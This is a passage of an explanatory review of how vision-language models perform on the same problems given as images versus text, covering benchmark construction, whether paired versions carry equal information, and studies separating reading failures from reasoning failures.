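# Reasoning from images and from equivalent text in vision-language models

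## What does it mean to give a model the same problem as an image and as text?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini are VLMs, and so are openly released models such as Qwen3-VL. Many papers call these models "multimodal large language models". Because a VLM accepts both kinds of input, a researcher can give it the same problem as an image and as text and compare the answers. Models usually do better on the text version. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models, and all of them scored higher on text.

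Take four cities at the corners of a square: A at the top left, then B, C and D going clockwise. Three roads join them, one from A to C, one from B to C and one from B to D. Can a driver get from A to D? In the image version the model receives a drawing with four labelled dots and three lines, two of which cross in the middle of the square without a junction. In the text version it receives the list "A–C, B–C, B–D" and the same question. The answer is yes in both, by way of C and then B. This is a paired problem: one problem with one correct answer, in an image version and a text version. (Anyone who mistook the crossing for a junction would also answer yes, for a bad reason. Scoring only final answers misses this.)

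### Two routes into the model

The text version goes through fewer processing steps than the image. A tokenizer splits the list into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and the model looks up a vector for each token in a table. These vectors go straight into the language backbone, which is the language model inside the VLM and consists of a stack of layers. In each layer, every token's vector picks up information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the input and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

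The drawing starts as a grid of pixels, say 448 by 448. Two other components must process it before the backbone can use it. The vision encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector. In Qwen2.5-VL, a widely used open model, a patch is 14 pixels on a side, according to *Better Supervised Fine-tuning for VQA* (2025), so this drawing yields 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. No patch holds a whole road. One holds a bit of slanting line, another holds half of the letter B, and most are white. The encoder's many layers combine information across patches, so the vector for a bit of line can come to reflect the whole line.

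The projector, a small network, then maps the encoder's vectors into the input space of the backbone. In Qwen2.5-VL and its successor, it also merges each block of 2 × 2 vectors into one, which leaves 256 vectors for the drawing (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). Each of these vectors is called a visual token and represents part of the image. Other models don't merge vectors. PaliGemma's backbone, for example, gets all 1,024 visual tokens for an image of this size (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026, *Process then Retrieve*). The backbone then handles visual tokens much as it handles words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which summarises the Qwen2.5-VL design, describes the patch vectors as entering the context like the embedding of any other token.

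In *Position*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) write the path from image to answer as a chain of functions. An image x becomes the answer h(g(f(x))), where f is the vision encoder, g is the projector and h is everything after that. Text does not pass through f or g. Real systems are a little more complicated than this formula. Qwen3-VL, for instance, also takes features from three different depths of its encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the backbone.

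The text and image routes differ in two ways. In the text version, each entry in the list names a road and both its ends. In the image version, the visual tokens represent places in the picture, and the model has to infer from them that a road runs from B to C. The second difference is in training. Qwen3-VL was built from an existing language model, so its backbone had learned to reason over text before it received any visual tokens. The Qwen Team first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens, with the encoder and backbone frozen, and then trained all the parts together on roughly a trillion tokens. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *SEAM* that VLMs in general get their reasoning from the base language model, which receives text directly but images only through a noisy, indirect route.

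### The image-text gap, and the other "modality gap"

The image-text gap is accuracy on the text version minus accuracy on the image version, in percentage points. A model that solves 80% of a set of problems as text and 60% as images has a gap of 20 points. Hua and colleagues define it this way and also compute a relative gap, which divides the difference by the text accuracy. A drop from 90% to 80% and a drop from 40% to 30% are both 10 points, but the relative gaps are 11% and 25%. A weak model can also have a tiny gap merely because it is guessing on both versions. On yes-or-no questions like the one about the roads, guessing gets 50% right, so both of its scores would be near 50%.

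Many papers call this quantity the "modality gap", which is unfortunate because the term already had a different meaning. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) coined it for a property of models such as CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text, both producing vectors in a shared space. CLIP's contrastive training takes a batch of N images with their captions and, among the N² possible pairings, increases the similarity of the N true pairs and decreases that of the rest. Even after this training, the image vectors occupy one region of the space and the text vectors another. Liang and colleagues measure the separation as the difference between the average image vector and the average text vector. For CLIP, this difference has length 0.82, in a space where every image and text vector has length 1.

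That number is a distance between clouds of points, computed without asking the model a question or scoring an answer. Liang and colleagues find the separation even in untrained models with random weights. A VLM with random weights would do very badly on both versions of the road problem, so its image-text gap would be about zero.

The two senses of "modality gap" are easy to confuse partly because the systems overlap. LLaVA-1.5, an early open VLM, uses CLIP's image encoder as its vision encoder (*Counting Circuits*, 2026). Usage also varies between papers. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) use "modality gap" only for the separation of the vectors and call the difference in behaviour "cross-modal inconsistency". Shanbhag and colleagues use "modality gap" for both the separation of the vectors and a set of processing patterns, and blame both for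 weak performance on visual tasks. Separated vectors may reduce a model's accuracy, but that causal claim needs its own evidence.

### Same gap, different agreement

A gap is a difference between two averages, so it doesn't show which problems the model got right. In an invented example, two models each attempt 100 yes-or-no problems, both as images and as text.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
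| Both versions right | 60 | 48 |
| Only text right | 20 | 32 |
| Only image right | 0 | 12 |
| Neither right | 20 | 8 |
| Text accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Image accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Image-text gap | 20 points | 20 points |
| Answer agreement | 80% | 56% |

Text accuracy is the sum of the first two rows, and image accuracy is the sum of the first and third. Answer agreement is the share of problems on which the model gives the same answer to both versions. When the only possible answers are yes and no, two wrong answers must match, so agreement is the sum of the first and fourth rows.

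Model P never solves a problem as an image if it fails the text version. When the problems are given as images, it fails 20 that it solved as text and gains none. Model Q fails 32 that it solved as text but solves 12 that it had failed, so its net loss is also 20 and the two models have the same overall scores. Q's counts are exactly what we would expect if its text and image results were independent. For example, it solves 80% of the problems as text and 60% as images, and it solves 48% in both forms, which is 80% of 60%.

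Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) define consistency formally in *Cross-Modal Consistency in Multimodal Large Language Models*. A model is consistent if it gives the same answer to a problem in either form, provided that the conversion preserves everything needed to solve it. Real pairs meet that condition only approximately. Their consistency score is the share of pairs with matching answers, and they point out that it can be high or low regardless of accuracy. For example, a model that made the same mistake on every pair would score 100% for consistency and 0% for accuracy.

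When a question has more than two options, the four cells no longer determine how often the model's two answers agree, because both can be wrong but different. On four-option questions, P's agreement could be anything from 60% to 80%. *Lost in Translation* (2023) avoids this problem by using a looser standard, which counts a pair as consistent when both answers are right or both are wrong. Tang and colleagues compare the actual answers and add a baseline for chance agreement. If a model has accuracy p on both versions and the two answers are independent, both are right with probability p², and both are the same one of three wrong options with probability (1 − p)²/3. At 70% accuracy, this gives 52% agreement by chance, so an agreement figure means little unless we know how far it exceeds the baseline.

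Van Sprang and colleagues take the problems a model can solve in at least one form and measure the share it fails in another. They use three forms, which are image, text, and a mixture of the two. For the two forms in the table, the share is 25% for P (20 of 80) and 48% for Q (44 of 92).

The "only text right" cell is the most useful one for finding causes, because the model has shown that it can solve those problems. Some problems fall in that cell by chance, though. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same text problem can get different answers if it is asked twice. Van Sprang and colleagues remove that randomness by always taking the most probable token, but a trivial change of wording can still change the answer to a borderline problem.

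### How researchers make the pairs

The easiest method is rendered text, which means drawing the sentence that lists the roads as an image, usually in black letters on white. The image contains no map, so the model has to read the words and then solve the problem as it would have from the text. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (Lau, Nguyen and Low, 2026) makes such pairs from existing text problems, as do van Sprang and colleagues, *VISTA-Bench* (2026), and *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026).

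Tang and colleagues object that rendered text mostly tests whether a model can recognise symbols. They instead pair pictures with notations that specialists already use for the same things: a chessboard with the string that chess programs use to record a position, a drawing of a molecule with its chemical string, sheet music with a plain-text score, and a diagram of a network with a matrix. The matrix for the four cities has four rows and four columns, with a 1 wherever a road joins two cities. The row for A is 0, 0, 1, 0, because A's only road goes to C.

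A diagram can also be paired with an ordinary verbal description. Zhang and colleagues draw coloured circles with one arrow leaving each, and ask which colour a traveller reaches after a given number of steps from grey. The text version lists the arrows as rules, in shuffled order so that the last line does not reveal the answer. Geometry problems often match a drawn triangle with a paragraph about its sides and angles. A chart and its data table make a similar pair.

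Hua and colleagues keep the sentence but replace single words with pictures. In the road problem, for example, a picture of a road might replace the word "road". Their 1,516 questions contain between four and five such replacements on average. An image generator made the pictures for the main set, and a smaller set uses images retrieved from a collection.

A gap on rendered text and a gap on network diagrams therefore measure different things, so it would be a mistake to compare them as if they measured one weakness.

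The experimenter also decides how much the model may write before it answers. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes first, such as "from A the only road goes to C, and from C one can reach B". The steps become text tokens that the backbone can use like any others. This complicates the comparison, because a model that begins its reply to the drawing with "the roads are A–C, B–C and B–D" is more or less solving the text version from then on. Zhang and colleagues forbid written steps for this reason, and they put the question inside the image too, so that the model receives no text about the problem. Tang and colleagues ask for a chain of thought, as do van Sprang and colleagues. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) test models with and without one. For the condition without a chain of thought, they start the model's reply with "The correct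 answer is (", leaving only the letter of an option to write.

### Three explanations

On the perception account, models fail on the image version because they don't extract the details they need from the picture. The model misses the line from B to C, or merges the two crossing roads, and then reasons correctly about the wrong map. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) defends this view for abstract visual puzzles that are usually treated as tests of reasoning.

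According to the verbal-bottleneck account, a VLM can reason only over image content that has first taken a word-like form. It can therefore use "a road from B to C" but not the exact outline of a nameless squiggle. Shahgir and colleagues argue that the backbone retains the outline but the model can't use it because it has no name. Gao and colleagues make the stronger claim that the projector has already discarded whatever language expresses badly, which makes their view hard to distinguish from the perception account.

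Lau and colleagues propose the access account, in which the model extracts the image's content and could write it out correctly if asked, but does not apply the reasoning it would apply to text. On this account, the visual tokens contain all three roads, but the model does not search for a route as it would if given the written list.

More than one of these accounts could be true of the same model, but they predict different patterns of failure. Suppose a researcher keeps only the road diagrams whose roads the model can list without a mistake. The gap should nearly disappear on these diagrams if the perception account is right, but remain if the access account is right. The verbal-bottleneck account also predicts no gap here, since a road between two lettered cities is easy to put into words. But it predicts that the failures will return if the researcher replaces the letters with nameless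 squiggles, even if a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors can still tell the squiggles apart.

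## Do the image and the text carry the same information?

All three explanations concern a model that gets the same problem as an image and as text. If the text contains a fact that the image lacks, a model can do worse on the image even when its perception and reasoning are sound, so the pairs need checking first.

### Two standards for a fair pair

*IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical standard for when an image and a text carry the same information. The benchmark has 1,887 problems from mathematics, graph algorithms, science and chess, each with one image version and at least one text version. Each problem consists of an instruction P and representations R₁, …, Rₘ. Ideally, a bijection φ converts any one representation into any other, so that φ(Rᵢ) = Rⱼ. A bijection pairs each item on one side with exactly one item on the other, so the conversion can be reversed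 without loss.

Requiring a bijection between image and text rules nothing out for a single problem, because some bijection links any two objects, even unrelated ones. The requirement only has force if one fixed rule converts every problem in the set and another converts them all back. Strictly speaking, road maps fail even then, because moving city A a centimetre to the left changes the drawing but leaves the list as "A–C, B–C, B–D". Fu and colleagues draw their graphs in random styles, so they presumably don't want a bijection with pixels. They need every drawing of a graph to lead back to the same edges.

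Tang and colleagues use a more practical standard in their SEAM benchmark. They use specialists' notations and require that software can convert one version into the other and that a solver can reach the answer from either version alone. They aim to preserve the symbolic content, and grant that complete equivalence, down to line styles and the exact position of each node, is a theoretical ideal.

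### Same facts, different work

*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) draws a distinction that neither standard captures. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader can infer the same things from both. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, the same inferences are quick and easy to make from both.

The road map and the road list contain the same information about the roads, but using them takes different work. The list states which places each road connects. Someone with the map has to find both ends of each line, follow it through the crossing and decide that the crossing isn't a junction. But the map shows everything about C in one place, while someone with the list has to check the labels in every entry to find the roads that meet there. That's easy with three roads, but with three hundred most people would want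 the map.

Larkin and Simon explained why diagrams often help people. A sentence about two parallel lines cut by a third mentions three lines, while a drawing also shows the eight angles they make, which a person can pick out with almost no effort. But they were clear that the benefit depends on the procedures a reader has available. For example, someone who reads Russian in Cyrillic and English in Roman letters will struggle with Russian in Roman letters, even though the two alphabets correspond almost letter for letter.

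A VLM's language backbone was trained on far more lists than maps. An image-text gap on an informationally equivalent pair therefore shows that the two versions are computationally different for that model, but not that the model reasons worse about images. The edge list states which nodes are connected, whereas the model has to work that out from the drawing.

Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, argues that Simon's approach always compares representations together with a particular way of using them. In one of Simon's own examples, a rectangle is twice as long as it is wide, and a line joins the midpoints of its long sides. A sketch makes it obvious whether that line meets the diagonal inside the rectangle, while working it out from the sentence alone takes some laborious deduction. But a reader who sketches while reading the sentence gets the benefit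 of the diagram anyway. On this view, a gap between a model's performance on an image and on the equivalent text depends partly on the prompt, so a different prompt can change the gap even if the image and text stay the same.

### What a chessboard leaves out

Tang and colleagues describe a picture of a chessboard and its FEN string as having "perfect semantic equivalence". But FEN (Forsyth-Edwards Notation), the string that chess programs use, contains more than the picture does. This is a string from one of Fu and colleagues' chess puzzles:

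`r2qk2r/ppp2ppp/2n2n2/6B1/1b2N1b1/5N2/PPP1PPPP/R2QKB1R w KQkq - 6 8`

The part before the first space lists the pieces row by row, with capitals for White, small letters for Black and digits for runs of empty squares. A plain picture of the board shows only this information. The "w" means White is to move, and "KQkq" means both players may still castle on either side. The dash means no pawn can be captured en passant. Six half-moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move, and the game is at move 8.

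A reader can work out some of this from the picture. Black's bishop on b4 attacks White's king on e1, and no player may end a turn in check, so it must be White's turn. The picture doesn't settle castling rights, because a king that has moved and come back looks the same as one that never moved. With both kings and all four rooks on their home squares, the picture fits sixteen combinations of rights. GPT-4, given the image version of this puzzle, wrote that Black could not castle "due to the king's move earlier". A still picture of the pieces could not show such a move, and the FEN string contradicts GPT-4's claim.

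The missing fields are irrelevant to counting White's knights, but they can matter when a question asks for a legal move, as some of Tang and colleagues' questions do, unless the question supplies the rights.

PGN (Portable Game Notation) records the whole game. A short one might read "1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Qh5 Nf6 4. Qxf7# 1-0". The "#" marks checkmate and "1-0" means that White won, so a reader can name the winner without a board. A reader who has only a picture of the final position must notice that White's queen on f7 attacks the king, that a bishop on c4 protects the queen, and that the king has nowhere to go. Replaying the PGN produces the FEN, and the FEN is enough to draw the picture, but neither step can be reversed.

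Fu and colleagues used 257 games to test all of these formats and a plain list of which piece stands on which square. The models had to say whether White won, Black won or neither did. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board image | 54.3 | 41.5 | 45.7 |
| List of pieces | 50.4 | 60.1 | 27.5 |
| FEN | 50.4 | 74.4 | 8.1 |
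| PGN | 85.7 | 66.3 | 69.8 |
| Gap using the list | −3.9 | 18.6 | −18.2 |
| Gap using FEN | −3.9 | 32.9 | −37.6 |
| Gap using PGN | 31.4 | 24.8 | 24.1 |

When the text version is PGN, GPT-4 Turbo scores 31.4 points higher from text than from the image. With FEN, it scores slightly higher from the image on the same games. Gemini's gap between text and image changes by more than 60 points between the two formats. The list of pieces matches the picture's contents most closely, and with it one model does better from text, one does better from the image, and one does nearly equally well from both.

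Gemini scored 8.1% on FEN, while guessing would have scored four times as high. It must have kept giving an answer that is rarely right, such as "no winner". The score probably reflects that default answer more than how the model reads positions.

Fu and colleagues also do not report whether they removed the "#" and the final result from the PGN inputs. If "1-0" was still there, the model could nearly copy the answer. The 85.7% accuracy seems low for copying, which is weak evidence that the result was removed. If just the "#" remained, the model only had to work out who made the last move. In either case, the comparison would barely test whether the model can read a position, and rerunning it without the marks would be easy.

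The choice of text format also affects the benchmark's main result. GPT-4 Turbo's average gap over the four subjects is 18.7 points when each subject uses its best text format, but 14.9 when chess uses FEN instead of PGN. Comparing the best of several text formats with a single image also favours text, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

### Plots that don't determine their functions

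Some pairs fail in the other direction, because the image has lost something. Fu and colleagues ask whether a function is even (its plot is a mirror image about the vertical axis), odd or neither. One of their functions is

f(x) = (7x⁶ − 3x⁵ + x² − 21.76) / (2x⁶ + 4x⁴ + 3x² + 11.34).

The function is neither even nor odd, because the x⁵ term changes sign when x does and the other terms don't. Its value is about 1.55 at x = 2 and about 2.44 at x = −2, a difference that is easy to see. The values at 0.5 and −0.5 differ by only 0.015, so a plot of just the middle would look symmetrical. GPT-4 was given the full plot and answered "even", missing an asymmetry that is visible only in the top corners.

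If the coefficient of x⁵ were −0.001 instead of −3, the function would still be neither even nor odd, but its plot would be indistinguishable from that of an even function at any ordinary size. A plot covers a limited range with lines that have some thickness, so countless formulas produce the same picture and no rule can recover the original formula from it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and went through the plots by hand, keeping those that clearly showed the relevant property. This replaces the bijection with the weaker requirement that the picture determine the answer to the question, but not necessarily the formula.

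For most purposes the weaker requirement is the sensible one, but it still allows one format to require more work than the other. Another of their tasks is to count the breakpoints of a function made of straight pieces, which are the points where the slope suddenly changes. The written formula lists each piece on its own line, so the solver can count the lines and subtract one.

### Descriptions that do part of the work

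When a picture has no standard notation, someone has to describe it in words, and the description can easily include part of the solution. Fu and colleagues first had GPT-4 write the descriptions for their science questions, but dropped them because they often contained reasoning and outside knowledge, which inflated the text scores. One of the researchers then wrote the descriptions by hand, under instructions to add nothing beyond the figure.

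Some text versions still gave away information that the model had to work out from the image. One question shows two beakers with blue dots and asks which solution is more concentrated. The text version states that Solution A has 8 particles and Solution B has 4. This describes the picture accurately but removes the need to count, a step where models tend to make mistakes. Another question asks how many chlorine atoms a drawn molecule has, and its text version supplies the formula C₈H₇Cl, which gives away the answer because reading the drawing was the whole problem. GPT-4 Turbo's gap of about 25 points on the chemistry questions therefore partly reflects counting that only the image version required.

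Descriptions can lose information too. A circuit question asks which of four switches would send the most current through a location Q. The description lists the resistors in each branch but not where Q is, so the solver has to assume that every branch feeds Q.

Stating a count in the text is fair if the experiment is meant to measure how much harder the whole task is from a picture. But the result can't then show that the model reasons worse from images, because the model had to count first when it was given the image.

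### Testing a pair on people

*GSM8K-V* (Yuan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) converts 1,319 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into sequences of cartoon scenes, about four per problem. GPT-4.1 broke each problem into facts and spread them over the scenes, and an image generator drew the scenes. Two people then checked each problem against its images. In one problem, Violetta has $20 and buys crayons in five colours at $2 each. The pictures include a shop assistant pointing at a price list, and in the last one Violetta asks in a speech bubble how much change she will get.

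Unlike most builders of paired problems, Yuan and colleagues also asked people to solve the problems from the images. The participants got 91.2% right. The answers are whole numbers, so lucky guesses would be rare, and about nine in ten images must contain enough information for a person to solve the problem. Missing information can therefore explain at most about 9 percentage points of a model's error rate. Gemini-3-Pro, the best of 34 models, failed about 41% of the image problems, so other causes must explain at least 32 points.

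| Accuracy (%) | Original text | Scene descriptions | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not reported | not reported | 91.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 95.7 | not reported | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 55.1 | 29.6 |
| GLM-4.5V | 90.6 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 94.1 | 47.3 | 21.9 |

GPT-5 got 95.0% on text and 30.1% on images, though Yuan and colleagues ran it at its minimal reasoning setting.

The human result is limited because there is no human score on the original text, so the models' gaps can't be compared with a human gap. Yuan and colleagues also use the word "annotators" both for the people who answered from the images and for the seven who checked the images against the texts. Some of those who answered may therefore have seen the original texts, which would have given them an advantage. People also fill in what the pictures omit. In one problem, a fog bank takes 10 minutes to cover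 every 3 miles of a city. Still pictures can show it crossing one 3-mile stretch, but the viewer has to assume that it covers the other stretches at the same rate.

The table's middle column, which is the most informative, gives the models' accuracy when they received the written scene descriptions from which the generator had drawn the images. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 55.1% with these descriptions, and then to 29.6% with the images. Nearly 40 points of its 65-point drop therefore occurred when the problem was still presented as text. The other two models in that column also had a larger first drop than second.

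Yuan and colleagues explain why the descriptions are hard. If someone eats five apples, the first scene might describe a person, a table and apples, and a later scene the same person and table without the apples. The original sentence states that the person ate the apples, but a reader has to infer this from the scenes, whether they are described in words or shown in pictures. This undercuts Yuan and colleagues' claim that the pairs isolate visual failures, because much of the gap comes from turning statements into scenes. The split between this effect and visual failures isn't exact, since an image and its description may differ slightly in detail.

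The pictures also contain irrelevant objects and plausible distractors that are not in the original problems. Yuan and colleagues added these deliberately, such as the eraser and pencil in Violetta's price list. They attribute only a small share of errors to these additions, but the additions still mean that the two versions contain different information.

### Checks for a fair pair

- People who see only the image do about as well as people who see only the text, and the researchers report both scores.
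- Every fact that bears on the answer is recoverable from both versions, including unwritten ones such as whose turn it is.
- The text states no count, label or relation that the experiment is meant to test the model on finding in the picture.
- The text contains no marker of the answer, such as a "#" or a final result.
- Distractors appear in both versions or in neither.
- The gap keeps its direction when a second reasonable text format replaces the first.

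## Do models reason worse when the same words are shown as a picture?

Rendered text meets most of these conditions automatically. The image contains the same words as the text version, so it can't leave out castling rights or add an eraser to a price list, and the text can't state a count that the model would have to work out from the image. The only extra step is reading the words, so a model that does worse on the image has either misread them or processed them differently after reading them.

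In one problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, Marissa wants to average 4 miles per hour on a 12-mile trail. She walks 4 miles in the first hour and 2 in the second, and the task is to find how fast she must walk the rest. The whole trail should take 3 hours, so she has one hour for the last 6 miles and must walk at 6 miles per hour. Qwen3-VL-8B worked this out step by step when given the problem as text, but answered 12 with no working when given the same words as an image.

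### Five ways to ask

This example comes from *Reading, Not Thinking*, which compares seven models on seven benchmarks. The models received the questions in five forms. The first three were plain text, an image of the whole prompt, and an image of the question with the instruction typed separately. In the other two, the model first transcribed the words in the image, then solved the question either in the same reply or in a second call that contained only its transcription, as text.

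| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Text | Image of everything | Image, typed instruction | Own transcription, second call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.83 | 96.51 | 85.14 | 68.16 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.30 | 95.30 | 95.22 | 94.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.07 | 94.92 | 4.47 | 96.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.56 | 30.71 | 39.58 | 94.77 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.01 | 42.53 | 49.51 | 87.87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.48 | 24.79 | 20.24 | 20.17 |
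| Pixtral-12B | 3.79 | 8.11 | 4.93 | 55.12 |

When the image contains everything, only Qwen3-VL-8B loses more than 60 points, although the paper describes drops of that size for several models. InternVL3-8B loses 35 points, and the other five models do about as well from the image as from text, or a little better.

Some of the text scores are suspiciously low. Pixtral-12B solves 3.79% of the problems from the original text and 55.12% from its own transcription of them. A transcription can't contain more information than the original, so the difference almost certainly comes from the prompt or the scoring. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solves 19.48% of these grade-school problems, yet Lau and colleagues find that it solves 63.80% of a set of competition problems when prompted to reason step by step. The GSM8K prompt in *Reading, Not Thinking* doesn't include that instruction. It instructs the model to put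 only the final answer between two tags, which could easily lead a model to write nothing else.

Qwen2.5-VL-32B solves 94.92% of the problems when the formatting instruction is part of the image and 4.47% when the same instruction is typed next to the image. The typed version also begins by telling the model to follow the instruction in the image, although the image contains only a word problem. The model may have stopped showing its working, or the scoring program may have failed to find its answers. The problem was in an image both times, so the 90-point difference can't be an effect of showing the problem as an image.

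Whether the instruction is typed or included in the image can change which format scores higher. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions in 57 subjects, InternVL3-8B scores 59.83% when the whole prompt is text, 33.93% when the whole prompt is an image, and 69.09% when the question is an image but the instruction is typed. The image score is therefore about 26 points below the text score with the instruction in the image, and about 9 points above it with the instruction typed.

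### How common is the gap?

Most MMLU questions take fewer steps to solve than a word problem, so the results should depend less on whether the model interprets the prompt as allowing it to write those steps out. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B are indeed steadier. On MMLU, it scores 78.44% from text and 71.01% from images in *Reading, Not Thinking*, and 75.99% and 68.46% in *VISTA-Bench*. The gap is about 7.5 points in both papers, even though the two teams rendered the questions separately and used different prompts.

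*VISTA-Bench* covers many more models with its own set of 1,500 questions, each shown once as text and once with the same words in an image. Of these, 500 are text only, and the other 1,000 ask about a picture that the model sees in both versions. All 30 models in the main results are less accurate overall when the words are in an image, but the loss ranges from 0.3 points for MiMo-VL-7B-RL to 31.0 for NEO-9B-SFT. On the 500 questions without a picture, NEO-9B-SFT falls from 69.2% to 28.6%, which is close to what guessing among four options would give. Since it can answer many of these questions as text, it apparently has great difficulty reading them in an image.

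Across 18 of the models, the gap is larger on questions that consist only of words, averaging 15.2 points, than on questions that also include a picture, where it averages 10.5. The researchers think a picture helps the model recover from a misread word because it narrows down what the question could be about.

In *VisTIRA*, Khaki, Singh and colleagues (2026) report that the gap between text and image performance shrinks as models get larger. They used a language model to convert written mathematics problems into LaTeX, a typesetting language, and rendered the result as images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 58.77% of 5,000 problems shown this way, and GPT-5 solved 73.94%. Adding a transcription from text-recognition software to the image helped smaller models more than larger ones, perhaps because smaller models are worse at reading text in images.

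But larger models don't consistently lose less in *VISTA-Bench*. In the InternVL3.5 family, the loss is 10.9 points with 2 billion parameters, 9.1 with 8 billion, 10.8 with 30 billion and 13.7 with 241 billion. The Qwen3-VL models lose 6.5, 6.7 and 15.9 points, from smallest to largest. Size may matter more for dense formulas than for ordinary questions, but it doesn't close the gap by itself.

### Small print, handwriting and real pages

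Changing the font doesn't change the words or the reasoning required, so any effect on accuracy should come from reading. *Reading, Not Thinking* tests a standard font, the same font in inverted colours, a monospaced font and imitation handwriting. Accuracy can vary by up to 47 points across these styles, and handwriting lowers it by far the most. Most models remain as accurate when the image resolution is halved, but their accuracy falls quickly below that.

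*VISTA-Bench* finds smaller effects of the same kind. Arial, Times New Roman and Cambria give similar results, while a brush-style script lowers Qwen3-VL-8B's MMLU score from 68.5% to 64.5%. Very small print also lowers accuracy. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's overall gap between text and image is 3.1 percentage points, but it grows to 7.7 with 9-point letters and 9.2 with the brush script. With large, clean letters, the gap nearly disappears, and in a few settings the model does slightly better from the image. But at a font size of 64 points, the lines wrap so often that accuracy levels off or falls.

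Van Sprang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the font had no effect on whether models give the same answer to the text and image versions of a problem. *Reading, Not Thinking* attributes the disagreement to the difference between measuring accuracy and measuring consistency, but that can't explain the largest changes in accuracy. If a font lowered a model's image accuracy from 95% to 48% while its text accuracy stayed at 95%, the model would have to give different answers to the two versions of at least 47% of the problems. The results more likely differ because the two studies used different fonts or models.

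Poor legibility therefore explains part of the gap in some experiments, as the perception account predicts, but not why Qwen3-VL-8B scores seven points lower on MMLU when the text is shown as an image in a plain font at an ordinary size.

*Reading, Not Thinking* also tests real documents, where the gap reverses. All five models tested on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, did better with images of the PDF pages than with the paper's text. GPT-5.2 rose from 51.92% with text to 77.25% with images, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 30.49% to 64.38%. The researchers suggest this is because models have seen many real documents in training but relatively few images of black text on a blank canvas.

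There is reason to doubt this. The researchers say they removed questions that depend on tables and figures, because the text version lacks them. But the main QASPER scores match, to two decimal places, scores that the appendix labels as coming from those figure-dependent questions. If that label is right, the page images contained answers that the text did not.

Missing figures can't fully explain the gap either. When the researchers rendered the papers' plain text as images, GPT-5.2 still scored 70.47%, keeping about 18.5 of the 25 points it had gained from real page images. (The appendix calls this model GPT-5, but its other scores match GPT-5.2's.) The text score of 51.92% is again the odd one. On another measure, the number of words an answer shares with the reference answer, page images beat text by only 4 points. It is too early to conclude that models reason better from a PDF page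 than from its words.

The other set of real images comes from Wikipedia, and the wording in its image-text pairs doesn't match exactly. In the paper's example about the French and Indian War, several sentences are worded differently in the screenshot and the text passage.

### Can a model solve what it has read?

Poor reading is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. Qwen3-VL-8B solves 30.71% of the GSM8K problems from images, but 94.77% from its own transcriptions of those images. For InternVL3-8B, the figures are 42.53% and 87.87%. Both models must have read nearly all the problems well enough to solve them.

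Transcribing and solving in one reply went badly, however. Three models scored zero on GSM8K that way. Two of them also scored zero on a set of four-option science questions, where guessing would get about 25%, so they probably failed to give answers in the expected format. GPT-5.2 solved 96.51% of the GSM8K images directly but only 68.16% of its own transcriptions, a gap that poor reading can't explain.

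Lau and colleagues run a better-controlled version of this test. They use MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and ask for step-by-step reasoning in every condition. Each model solves the original text, the image, and its own transcription of the image, three times each. If A stands for accuracy, the gap splits into two parts:

A(text) − A(image) = [A(text) − A(transcription)] + [A(transcription) − A(image)]

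The first bracket, which Lau and colleagues call the perception-control gap, is what the model loses because its transcription differs from the original. The second is what the model gains by solving from the transcription instead of the image, which they attribute to a failure of access.

Qwen3-VL-8B scores 75.53% from the original text, 76.40% from its own transcription and 70.87% from the image. The gap between text and image is 75.53 − 70.87 = 4.66 points. The perception part is 75.53 − 76.40 = −0.87 points, negative because the model did slightly better from its transcription than from the original. The access part is 76.40 − 70.87 = 5.53 points, or about 28 of the 500 problems.

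| MATH-500 accuracy (%) | InternVL3.5-1B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 45.07 | 50.87 | 63.80 | 75.53 |
| Own transcription | 44.73 | 52.93 | 64.80 | 76.40 |
| Image | 37.27 | 39.93 | 58.27 | 70.87 |
| Image-text gap | 7.80 | 10.94 | 5.53 | 4.66 |
| Perception part | 0.34 | −2.06 | −1.00 | −0.87 |
| Access part | 7.46 | 13.00 | 6.53 | 5.53 |

In all four models, nearly all of the gap on this measure comes from the second bracket. But the equation only adds and subtracts the same number, so whether the second bracket measures access depends on what happens when the model reads the image while solving.

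### What the 92% figure shows

As further evidence against the perception account, Lau and colleagues report that 92.36% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers on images occurred on problems that it could transcribe correctly. The counts are:

| Problems | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct transcription | 351 | 133 |
| Incorrect transcription | 5 | 11 |

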